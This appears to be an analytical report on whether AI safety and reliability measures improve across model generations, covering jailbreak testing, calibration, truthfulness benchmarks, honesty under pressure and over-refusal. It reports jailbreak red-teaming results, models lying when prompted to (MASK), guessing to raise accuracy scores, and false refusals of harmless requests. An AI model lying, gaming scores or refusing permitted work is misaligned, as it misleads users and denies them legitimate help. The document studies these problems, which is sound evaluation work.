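Suppose attackers could think of 10,000 attacks, and 1,000 of them work on a certain model. A benchmark consists of 100 of the working attacks, and the developer blocks 90 of those. The attack success rate on the benchmark falls from 100% to 10%, but 910 of the 10,000 attacks still work, so someone trying them at random needs about 11 attempts on average, up from 10.

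A better repair might block 90% of all working attacks, including those outside the benchmark. The attacker would then need about 100 attempts, but the benchmark would show the same 10%. Only a test with attacks the developer has never seen can distinguish the two repairs.

OpenAI's own tests show that results can differ between old attacks and adaptive ones. One test uses known prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as a document in a connected app. GPT-5.1 resisted 65% of them, GPT-5.2 resisted 97%, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them. Those results alone would suggest that the problem was solved. But in another test, which uses jailbreaks that adapt over the course of a conversation and switches off the production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did only about as well as GPT-5.5. The two tests cover different kinds of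 attack, and OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional.

Attackers also improve while the model stays the same. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the experienced attacker built by hand. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team responded with more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If the time needed to break a new model stays at six hours, both sides may have improved a great deal.

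Blocking old attacks is still worthwhile because many people will reuse ones they find online. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Some fixes are probably delayed as a result.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a way of keeping such repairs. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in the autumn, the company retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that its defences still covered them, and ran new automated attacks. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain for one generation, though some of it may apply only to kinds of attack that OpenAI already knew about.

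Testers could separate better defences from changes in the attackers by running the newest attacks on old models as well as new ones. If an attack takes minutes to break last year's model and hours to break this year's, the safeguards have improved. FAR.AI ran its toolkit on the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it found no universal jailbreaks in either generation, so the comparison couldn't show whether the newer models were more secure.

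## Have models become better calibrated?

There is no clear evidence that each generation of models is better calibrated than the last, even though calibration ought to be easier to improve than jailbreak resistance. No attacker adapts to the fixes, the mathematics is exact, and the standard method adds a single parameter to a trained model. On the one public leaderboard that has tracked calibration since early 2025, calibration error has fallen, but the models' rising accuracy alone could explain a larger drop.

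### Scoring confidence

Researchers can get a model's confidence in two ways. They can read off the probability the model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question, or they can ask the model to state a percentage. Either way, the usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (50–59%, 60–69% and so on), compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

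ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.3. ECE depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end. A bigger problem is that a useless model can get a perfect score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that a model has no calibration error if it always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence.

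The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between the confidence p in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If we group answers with the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into two terms:

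Brier = Σ (n_b / N) (conf_b − acc_b)² + Σ (n_b / N) acc_b (1 − acc_b)

The first, the calibration term, is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every group. The second, the refinement term, is small when confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so that the answers in each group are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect. But it is also small for a model that is nearly always correct, regardless of its stated confidence.

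A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration term of zero and a refinement term of 0.7 × 0.3, for a Brier score of 0.21. A second model that claims to be certain every time and is right 80% of the time has a calibration term of 0.2², or 0.04, and a refinement term of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Its total of 0.20 is the better (lower) score, even though its calibration is worse. A team that optimized for the Brier score could therefore improve its score for years just by making its models more accurate.

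The split also helps in interpreting real results. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. They dropped 13 that were badly posed or already solved. On the other 87, the model's average stated probability was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying 50% every time.

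Splitting that score with the success rates in their five confidence bands gives a calibration term of about 0.27 and a refinement term of about 0.08. Replacing each stated probability with its band's success rate would therefore remove most of the error, although the gain would be smaller on new problems. The model was better at ranking problems than at estimating its chances of solving them. About 71% of the time, a problem it solved had a higher stated probability than one it failed to solve. The set-up also made the model look worse than it would on problems chosen by someone else, because selecting problems with high estimates partly selects for overestimates.

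### A repair with one number

Guo and colleagues popularised the standard repair, temperature scaling, in 2017, after finding that the neural networks of the time were overconfident. A network first gives each option a raw score z, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number τ before that step:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

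Researchers choose the τ that gives the lowest loss on questions with known answers. If two options' raw scores differ by 4, the network gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 98%, and a τ of 2 reduces that to 88%. The same option still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change.

The method's weakness is that a τ fitted on one dataset often fails on another, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. This matters more for a chatbot that takes questions about law, cooking and chemistry than it did for a classifier with one task. The researchers propose adjusting the model itself during training, and report that this helped most on unfamiliar subjects in tests on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

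Language models are often reasonably well calibrated after their initial training on text, as one would expect from a loss that penalises both overconfidence and hedging. Preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, can undo some of this, and such interference makes small gains hard to accumulate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that preference training had made GPT-4 less well calibrated, and Jin and colleagues describe overconfidence as the main calibration failure in models trained this way. *Position* (2026) cites newer work in which reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, made calibration worse still. One likely reason is that a reward for being right, or for pleasing a reader, does not penalise misplaced certainty.

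Later work suggests that the information often remains inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one that controls their stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used training instead, and turned most of a model's confident errors into low-confidence ones without harming its reasoning.

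### Would larger models fix the problem?

The measures so far concern single answers. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied the calibration of whole passages by comparing a model's average loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average loss on text it has written itself. The two should be equal. A model with too much entropy writes incoherently, and one with too little repeats itself.

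Cao and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, mostly before any preference training. The entropy of the generated text was too high, and increasingly so as a passage got longer, because the model had to continue from each odd word it produced. On ordinary prose, larger models were hardly better than small ones. When the error is modeled as proportional to a power of model size, the exponent is about 0 for two older model families and about −0.13 for two newer ones.

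They give the example of an exponent of −0.10, which their theory predicts for one of the two prose collections. At that rate, ten times as much data, with models growing in proportion, would still leave 79% of the error. Cutting the error to a tenth would take 10¹⁰ times as much data, far more text than exists. For computer code, the newer families had an exponent of about −0.35, so the same reduction would take roughly 700 times as much data.

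Their explanation is that a model goes off course when it produces something it saw only once in training. More data repeats some of these rare items but adds new ones, and prose has more of them than code does. Developers still get long, coherent answers by blocking unlikely words or by training models to follow instructions. Both methods lower entropy, but they also raise the loss on human text and make the output less varied. In the largest instruction-trained models, entropy is now too low. Cao and colleagues prove that lowering entropy without raising the loss is possible in principle, though their procedure is impractical.

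This is a good reason not to wait for scale to fix the calibration of long passages. It is much weaker evidence about the confidence that models state in single answers, where size does seem to help. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Within each generation, the larger model had a better Brier score than the smaller one from the same family. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105.

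Newer models didn't always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation and far worse than the 0.1875 from guessing at random with 25% confidence. Brier scores also depend on accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 83% of the questions correctly and the volunteer only 71%, yet their scores were nearly equal, so the volunteer must have had a better sense of which answers were right.

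### The closest thing to a shared record

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions written by academics and other experts. Models output a confidence level with each answer. The calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. At launch, every model the researchers tested had an error above 70%.

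Scale AI, which helped create *Humanity's Last Exam*, publishes a leaderboard of models' accuracy and calibration error on it. In August 2025, the ten most accurate models on the leaderboard had an average accuracy of 18% and an average calibration error of 60%. By November 2026, the ten most accurate models with a calibration result on Scale Labs' page for the exam averaged 42% accuracy and 44% calibration error.

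Calibration error fell from 60% to 44%, but accuracy rose by 24 points over the same period, which can lower the error by itself. If a model always states 80% confidence, its calibration error is the gap between 80% and its accuracy. Each extra point of accuracy then takes a point off the error, even if the model is no better at recognising its mistakes. The table applies this reasoning to models named in the February and May 2026 versions of the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives the constant confidence that would produce each model's error.

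| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51% | 97% |

OpenAI's newer model has a much lower error than its older one, but this could be entirely because it answers more questions correctly. The error is nearly the same for the two Claude models. Confidence certainly varies more than assumed in the last column, so some models may have improved in ways that these totals don't show.

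The lowest calibration error on the leaderboard fell from 34% in August 2025 to 20% in November 2026, so there has been some accumulation in the narrow sense that the record improved. But the improvement wasn't widespread. The model that held the 2025 record got only 20% of the questions right. In November 2026, 17 models with a calibration result were more accurate than that model, but 16 of them had a higher calibration error.

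The exam itself accounts for part of the measured overconfidence. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and retested the same models. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45% to 36%, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 43%. The selection of questions also contributes, because the organisers rejected any that leading models could already answer. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, about 20 would be wrong. A test made of only those 20 questions would show 80% confidence and no correct answers.

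Calibration therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 46% on the exam, almost certainly from overconfidence, but on ConfidenceBench it was underconfident in all four question categories. Evidence of improvement between generations is convincing only if both models answered the same questions.

Most other studies use their own questions, and often their own measure. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) applies the exam's formula to 398 problems in theoretical computer science. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models from six labs stated more than 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. That share can't be compared with an ECE, and it doesn't show miscalibration by itself, because a well-calibrated model that is always 90% confident would also state high confidence in all its wrong answers. But the study also found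 that answers given with 90–100% confidence were right far less than 90% of the time.

### Why the cheap fixes haven't added up

A fitted temperature applies to only one model and one kind of question, and the next round of preference training makes it obsolete. Gains can still accumulate, because fitting a new temperature is easy and the same method still works. But outsiders rarely see the raw scores of commercial models, so they can't make the correction themselves or tell whether the developer did.

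Developers also have little to gain from competing on calibration. Scale calls calibration error an important metric but ranks models by accuracy, so a company that halved its model's error without answering more questions correctly would not move up the leaderboard. Speech recognition had one agreed score, but calibration has several, and the common ones are poor targets on their own. A model can reach an ECE of zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. It can also lower its Brier score just by becoming more accurate.

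Reporting the two terms of the Brier score separately for old and new models on the same questions would show whether calibration itself was improving. The calculation takes minutes once the models have answered, but no leaderboard for frontier models appears to publish the two terms.

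## Have models become more truthful?

Leading models give fewer false answers to hard factual questions than they did a year ago. The best score on AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers, rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54 a year later, although the questions changed in between. Some of the gain came from broader knowledge and some from less guessing, in proportions that varied by developer.

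Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Answering "I don't know" lowers a model's accuracy but not its truthfulness, because the answer isn't false. Honesty is whether a model's answers match what it believes. A model that answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia is wrong, but it is honest if that is what it learned. It is dishonest if it learned that the capital is Canberra and answers Sydney to agree with a user.

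### From popular myths to obscure facts

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, has 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. But scores correlate with models' general ability, so a higher score may show only that a model has learned more. The test also focuses on popular myths, which are a small part of what a model can get wrong.

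OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, has 4,326 short questions about obscure facts, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third mark made it possible to reward a model for declining to answer, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that people often report only accuracy, which isn't what SimpleQA's creators intended. By September 2025 some models were scoring close to 100%, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

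Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question is about the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Models can't search the web and are instructed in the prompt to answer only if they are confident.

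### Why guessing pays

OpenAI's explanation for why models still hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, starts with their initial training on text. A model can learn grammar from repeated patterns, but no pattern would let it work out a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model with only this initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but they argue that this only partly works because most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer.

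Guessing can never lower a model's score under that rule. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates this with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

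A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead of the newer model, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model answered about half as many questions, and its accuracy was only two points lower.

Now suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention scores 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 50%. Answering gains an average of 0.2 points when p is 60% and loses 0.2 when p is 40%. Under this scoring, o4-mini's total is −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini's is −4, which reverses their order.

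If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when p is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 therefore requires 75% confidence, and a penalty of 9 requires 90%. No single penalty suits every use, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong quiz answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust its threshold for answering.

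Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score could discourage a developer from adopting a useful fix. Four leading models answered the SimpleQA questions twice, and each withheld its answer if it judged that its two attempts disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their reported accuracies and net scores.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Net score, before → after |
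|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The repair lowered accuracy and raised the net score for every model, so a team choosing changes by accuracy would have rejected it. Only about a fifth to a third of the answers the models withheld would have been right, well below the 50% at which answering starts to raise the net score.

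Even without the repair, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 when the question stated the scoring rule. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. The models still overestimated their chances of being right, so better incentives alone wouldn't be enough.

Nor can incentives explain everything. All the large developers faced much the same leaderboards in 2025, yet their models guessed at very different rates.

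### From 4.8 to 54

AA-Omniscience uses the rule with a penalty of 1. If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains a times, its net score is

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A score of zero on AA-Omniscience means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement of 16 November, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), ranked Claude Opus 4.1 first with 4.8, and only two of the other 35 models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* soon reported a score of 13 for Google's new model. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 33. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44, before the test was revised in October. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5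 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The last two steps aren't on the same scale. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that were too easy to separate current models, along with 600 it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones.

Removing easy questions lowers a model's score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model scores 44 on a test where every model gets the same tenth of the questions right. Without those questions, it would score (44 − 10) / 0.9, or about 38. Most models did score lower on the new version, though Claude Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46. The change of test therefore probably didn't create the improvement in the top scores, but subtracting 4.8 from 54 doesn't measure that improvement.

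Artificial Analysis handled the change better than many benchmark makers do. It ran 86 models on the new questions at once, so anyone can compare old and new models on the same version. It also found that models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. Developers had hardly had time to train on the published set, which was new, so this is little evidence about contamination so far. But it provides a baseline, and if models start to do much better on the published questions than on the private ones, contamination will be the likely reason.

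Small gains are still hard to detect. With 3,000 questions, the leading models' scores could shift by two or three points either way depending on which questions were chosen. The two-point difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could easily be due to the choice of questions.

### Knowledge and restraint

A net score can rise because a model knows more or because it guesses less. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate for the second part, which is the share of not-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or admissions of not knowing. If A is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, then a fraction h × (1 − A) of all questions get a wrong answer, and so

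Net score = A − h × (1 − A)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, the highest at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Its score is therefore about 20 (57 − 0.86 × 43). If its hallucination rate fell to 30% and its accuracy stayed the same, it would score 44. If its accuracy rose to 68%, the best figure on the current version of the test, and its hallucination rate stayed the same, it would score about 40.

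These two improvements partly fix the same errors, because the model would learn to answer some questions that it would otherwise have learned to decline. Separately they add about 24 and 20 points, but together they would add 38 rather than 44, bringing the score to 58.

The table applies the formula to real models. Figures marked with a tilde come from solving that formula for the missing quantity, and the last column is accuracy minus net score.

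| Model | Version of test | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | ~−10 | 39% | 81% | ~49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 20 | 57% | 86% | ~37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 13 | ~54% | ~88% | ~41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 33 | ~55% | 50% | ~22 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 54 | ~59% | 11% | ~5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 4.8 | 36% | 48% | ~31 |
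| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 26 | ~46% | 36% | ~20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 43 | 67% | ~73% | ~24 |

Google's progress came mostly from models declining to answer questions they would otherwise have got wrong. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the new model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, while accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current version of the test, although it answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1. Such a large drop between two releases looks much more like the result of a deliberate change in training than of many small gains.

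OpenAI's models improved in the opposite order, first in accuracy and then in restraint. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose a lot but the models guessed about as readily as before, so wrong answers fell only because the models answered more questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra's score of 44 must include a large gain in restraint. Its accuracy was at most 65%, because it wasn't among the three most accurate entries on the leaderboard, and the lowest of those scored 65%. With that accuracy, a score of 44 requires a hallucination rate of about 60% or less.

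Anthropic's models were the most restrained at launch and had become more so by Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1, which belongs to a different line of models, then had about twice Opus 4.7's hallucination rate. Part of this difference arises because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25, for a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, although it gives no more wrong answers than before.

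If Fable 5.1 had gained all of its extra accuracy in that way, its rate would have been about 60%. The rate was actually about 73% because the number of false answers rose slightly, from roughly 20 per 100 questions to 24. Fable 5.1 therefore didn't fully keep the earlier Claude model's restraint, but it still gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.1 did.

The best score has improved at every point since launch, and all three developers now do better than they did a year ago. But their models became more restrained in large steps, at different times, and one developer's models later lost some of that restraint. Gains have accumulated in the field's best score, though there is little sign of a shared method that every developer keeps and refines.

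The split between knowledge and restraint is also imperfect, because lucky guesses count as knowledge. A model that stops guessing will usually lose a little accuracy, as the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did.

### Can restraint go too far?

The hallucination rate is a poor target on its own, since a model that declines every question scores 0%. Before the October revision, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model doesn't need much knowledge to decline questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question in Māori, where a model that knows none of the language can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

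The net score is harder to exploit, but a model that declined every question would still score zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models at launch. The most cautious of those models still attempted 42% of the questions.

Gemini 4 Argon shows why both numbers matter. It has the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59% correctly. Argon may have less knowledge than Carbon, or it may be declining to give answers that would have been right. One could test this by telling Argon to guess at every question and measuring how much its accuracy rises.

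Developers now have some reason to care about both accuracy and the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its main index of model ability, where accuracy counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. For a model with 55% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, an extra guess raises that part of the index only if it is more than about 71% likely to be right. This is close to the main scoreboard Kalai and colleagues ask for, one that doesn't reward guessing.

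But this incentive is weak. GPT-5.5 reached the top of the index in April 2026 despite a hallucination rate of 86%, because its gains elsewhere outweighed the penalty for hallucinating.

### Honesty under pressure

The tests so far compare what a model says with the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) instead compares it with what the model appears to believe. The researchers first give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie. For example, the prompt might cast the model as a company's press officer and ask about a fault the company wants to hide. Then they ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and use those replies to establish the model's belief. An AI judge works out what each reply asserts, and a program compares the results.

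A model has lied if its reply under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if that belief contradicts the facts. A model that sticks to a mistaken belief is therefore honest but inaccurate, so the honesty and accuracy scores can move separately. Evasive replies, refusals and cases where the model has no clear belief go into a separate category.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the more than 1,500 examples, which fall into six categories. Some are questions about widely known facts, and others give the model private information and encourage it to tell the user something else. Some test whether it will defend a falsehood it has just told, invent statistics or continue a draft that contains false claims. The last category consists of direct requests to write disinformation.

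Even leading models readily lied under this pressure. In the original tests, larger models were more accurate but no more honest, as one would expect if ignorance isn't the problem. A model has to know the truth to lie about it, so learning more facts could raise its AA-Omniscience score by many points without making it more honest. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully could even make it less honest, because many of the prompts that pressure it to lie are instructions.

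MASK also has an abstention problem, because a model that evades every awkward question never lies. A falling rate of lies therefore counts as progress only if the share of honest answers rises too. Some of the categories also measure something other than lying to a user. For example, disinformation written on request deceives other people, and refusing to write it reflects good judgement about harmful requests as much as honesty.

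Determining what a model believes is harder. MASK infers the belief from what the model says when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, so a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would count as honest but mistaken.

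## Have refusals become more precise?

Newer models are usually better than older ones at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But when testers give successive models the same test, the rates of complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones rarely both fall by a clear margin. More often, one falls a lot while the other stays level or rises.

One error is the false refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that Llama 2, when asked how to kill a Python process, refused to explain how to "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process". The other error is harmful compliance, in which a model gives a dangerous or abusive answer to a direct request that uses no jailbreak tricks.

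A model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, but it also refuses every harmless one. Answering everything has the opposite problem. Smaller changes can also involve this tradeoff. For example, training a model on more refusals may make it warier of every request that sounds risky, whatever the user wants.

### When fewer refusals are not progress

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, can separate a change in caution from a real improvement. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. If both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

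d′ = z(1 − F) + z(1 − C)

F is the false refusal rate, C is the harmful compliance rate, and z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. A larger d′ means the model better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, wherever it sets its threshold for refusing.

| Model | False refusals | Harmful compliance | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 2.93 |
| B | 2% | 19% | 2.93 |
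| C | 2% | 5% | 3.70 |

A developer could turn model A into model B just by raising the threshold for refusal. False refusals would fall by four fifths, but the model would be no better at recognising harm. Turning A into C requires a model that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

Real models don't have a single suspicion score, and nobody knows whether the distributions are normal. When both error rates are below 1%, d′ also depends on a few unusual requests, so small differences in d′ mean little.

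### XSTest and OR-Bench

Early safety tests mostly counted harmful answers, so a developer could improve a model's score by making it refuse more. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, the first test suite designed to count false refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports that XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten types and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 harmless but toxic-sounding prompts written by language models.

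Good models now make few errors on either test. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of 21 open models, Qwen 2.5 72B refused none of the harmless prompts on XSTest and complied with none of the harmful ones. On OR-Bench, the 32-billion-parameter version refused 0.17% of the harmless prompts and complied with none of the harmful ones. Both models date from 2024. The prompts are public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

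*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) avoids this problem by generating new prompts. An AI model writes them from sources such as Wikipedia and a database of AI incidents, automatic checks remove unsuitable ones, and the final selection favours prompts on which models disagree. Two people checked 200 of the prompts meant to be harmless and agreed that 198 were.

False refusals are still common on these prompts. Claude 3.5 refused 32% of the harmless ones, and five Qwen 3.5 models refused between 16% and 21%. OR-Bench and the new prompts rank models in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.78. For XSTest the correlation is −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so XSTest is no longer much use for telling which leading models refuse too often.

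### Why studies disagree about the trend

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked 16 open models to rate how offensive a text was, usually from the point of view of someone of a given race, religion, gender or disability. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time. The rate fell to 23% for Llama 3 8B, 6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. In Gemma, Google's open family, the rate rose from less than 0.2% in the first versions to 13% in Gemma 2 9B.

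The rise in Gemma depends heavily on the prompt. Gemma 2 9B almost never refused unless the prompt assigned it an identity. With an identity, it refused about 40% of the time when it could answer in its own words. This was one of three answer formats, so these refusals account for nearly all of the 13%. When the same model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, it refused 0.05% of the time.

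Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behaviour is stable from one generation of a model family to the next, but their evidence is weak. They rely on ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups, on which the false refusal rate was 6.6% for Llama 2 7B and 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, Llama 3 8B, released between those two, had a rate of 17%, and on OR-Bench, Llama 3.1's rate was about a third of Llama 2's. Their statistical test of whether families differ more than generations do was also inconclusive.

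The choice of prompts can affect the false refusal rate more than the choice of model. Llama 2 7B's rate was 7% on ToxiGen, about 10% on XSTest and OR-Bench, 30% when it had to rate politeness and 77% when it had to rate offensiveness. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) reworded 2,000 benchmark prompts five times each, kept versions that safety filters scored as borderline, and added a safety instruction. Llama 2 7B refused 59% of these prompts. Models often answered one wording and refused another that meant the same thing.

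This happens because models partly react to words that tend to appear in harmful requests. For example, Llama 3 8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might be discriminatory. A test full of such words will produce many more false refusals than a test without them, and a developer can fix one type of prompt without affecting the others.

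SSP-Bench suggests a trade-off between caution and precision. Across 24 models, those that handled more harmful prompts safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between unsafe responses to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones.

The choice of prompts and models probably explains much of this difference too. SSP-Bench favours prompts on which models disagree, and these are likely to lie close to the threshold, where differences in caution matter most. The audit includes weak models that do badly on both counts, such as Airavata, an Indian model that refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and complied with 12% of the harmful ones. We can't tell from either correlation whether new models are better than old ones, because both mix models of different ages.

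### The same test for old and new models

To tell whether refusals have become more precise, we need both error rates for successive models on the same prompts. The table shows comparisons from the audit and SSP-Bench, with d′ calculated from those rates.

| Test | Models | False refusals | Harmful compliance | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1% → 3.7% | 0.3% → 0.5% | 4.0 → 4.4 |
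| OR-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.3 70B | 3.7% → 0.3% | 0.5% → 4.4% | 4.4 → 4.5 |
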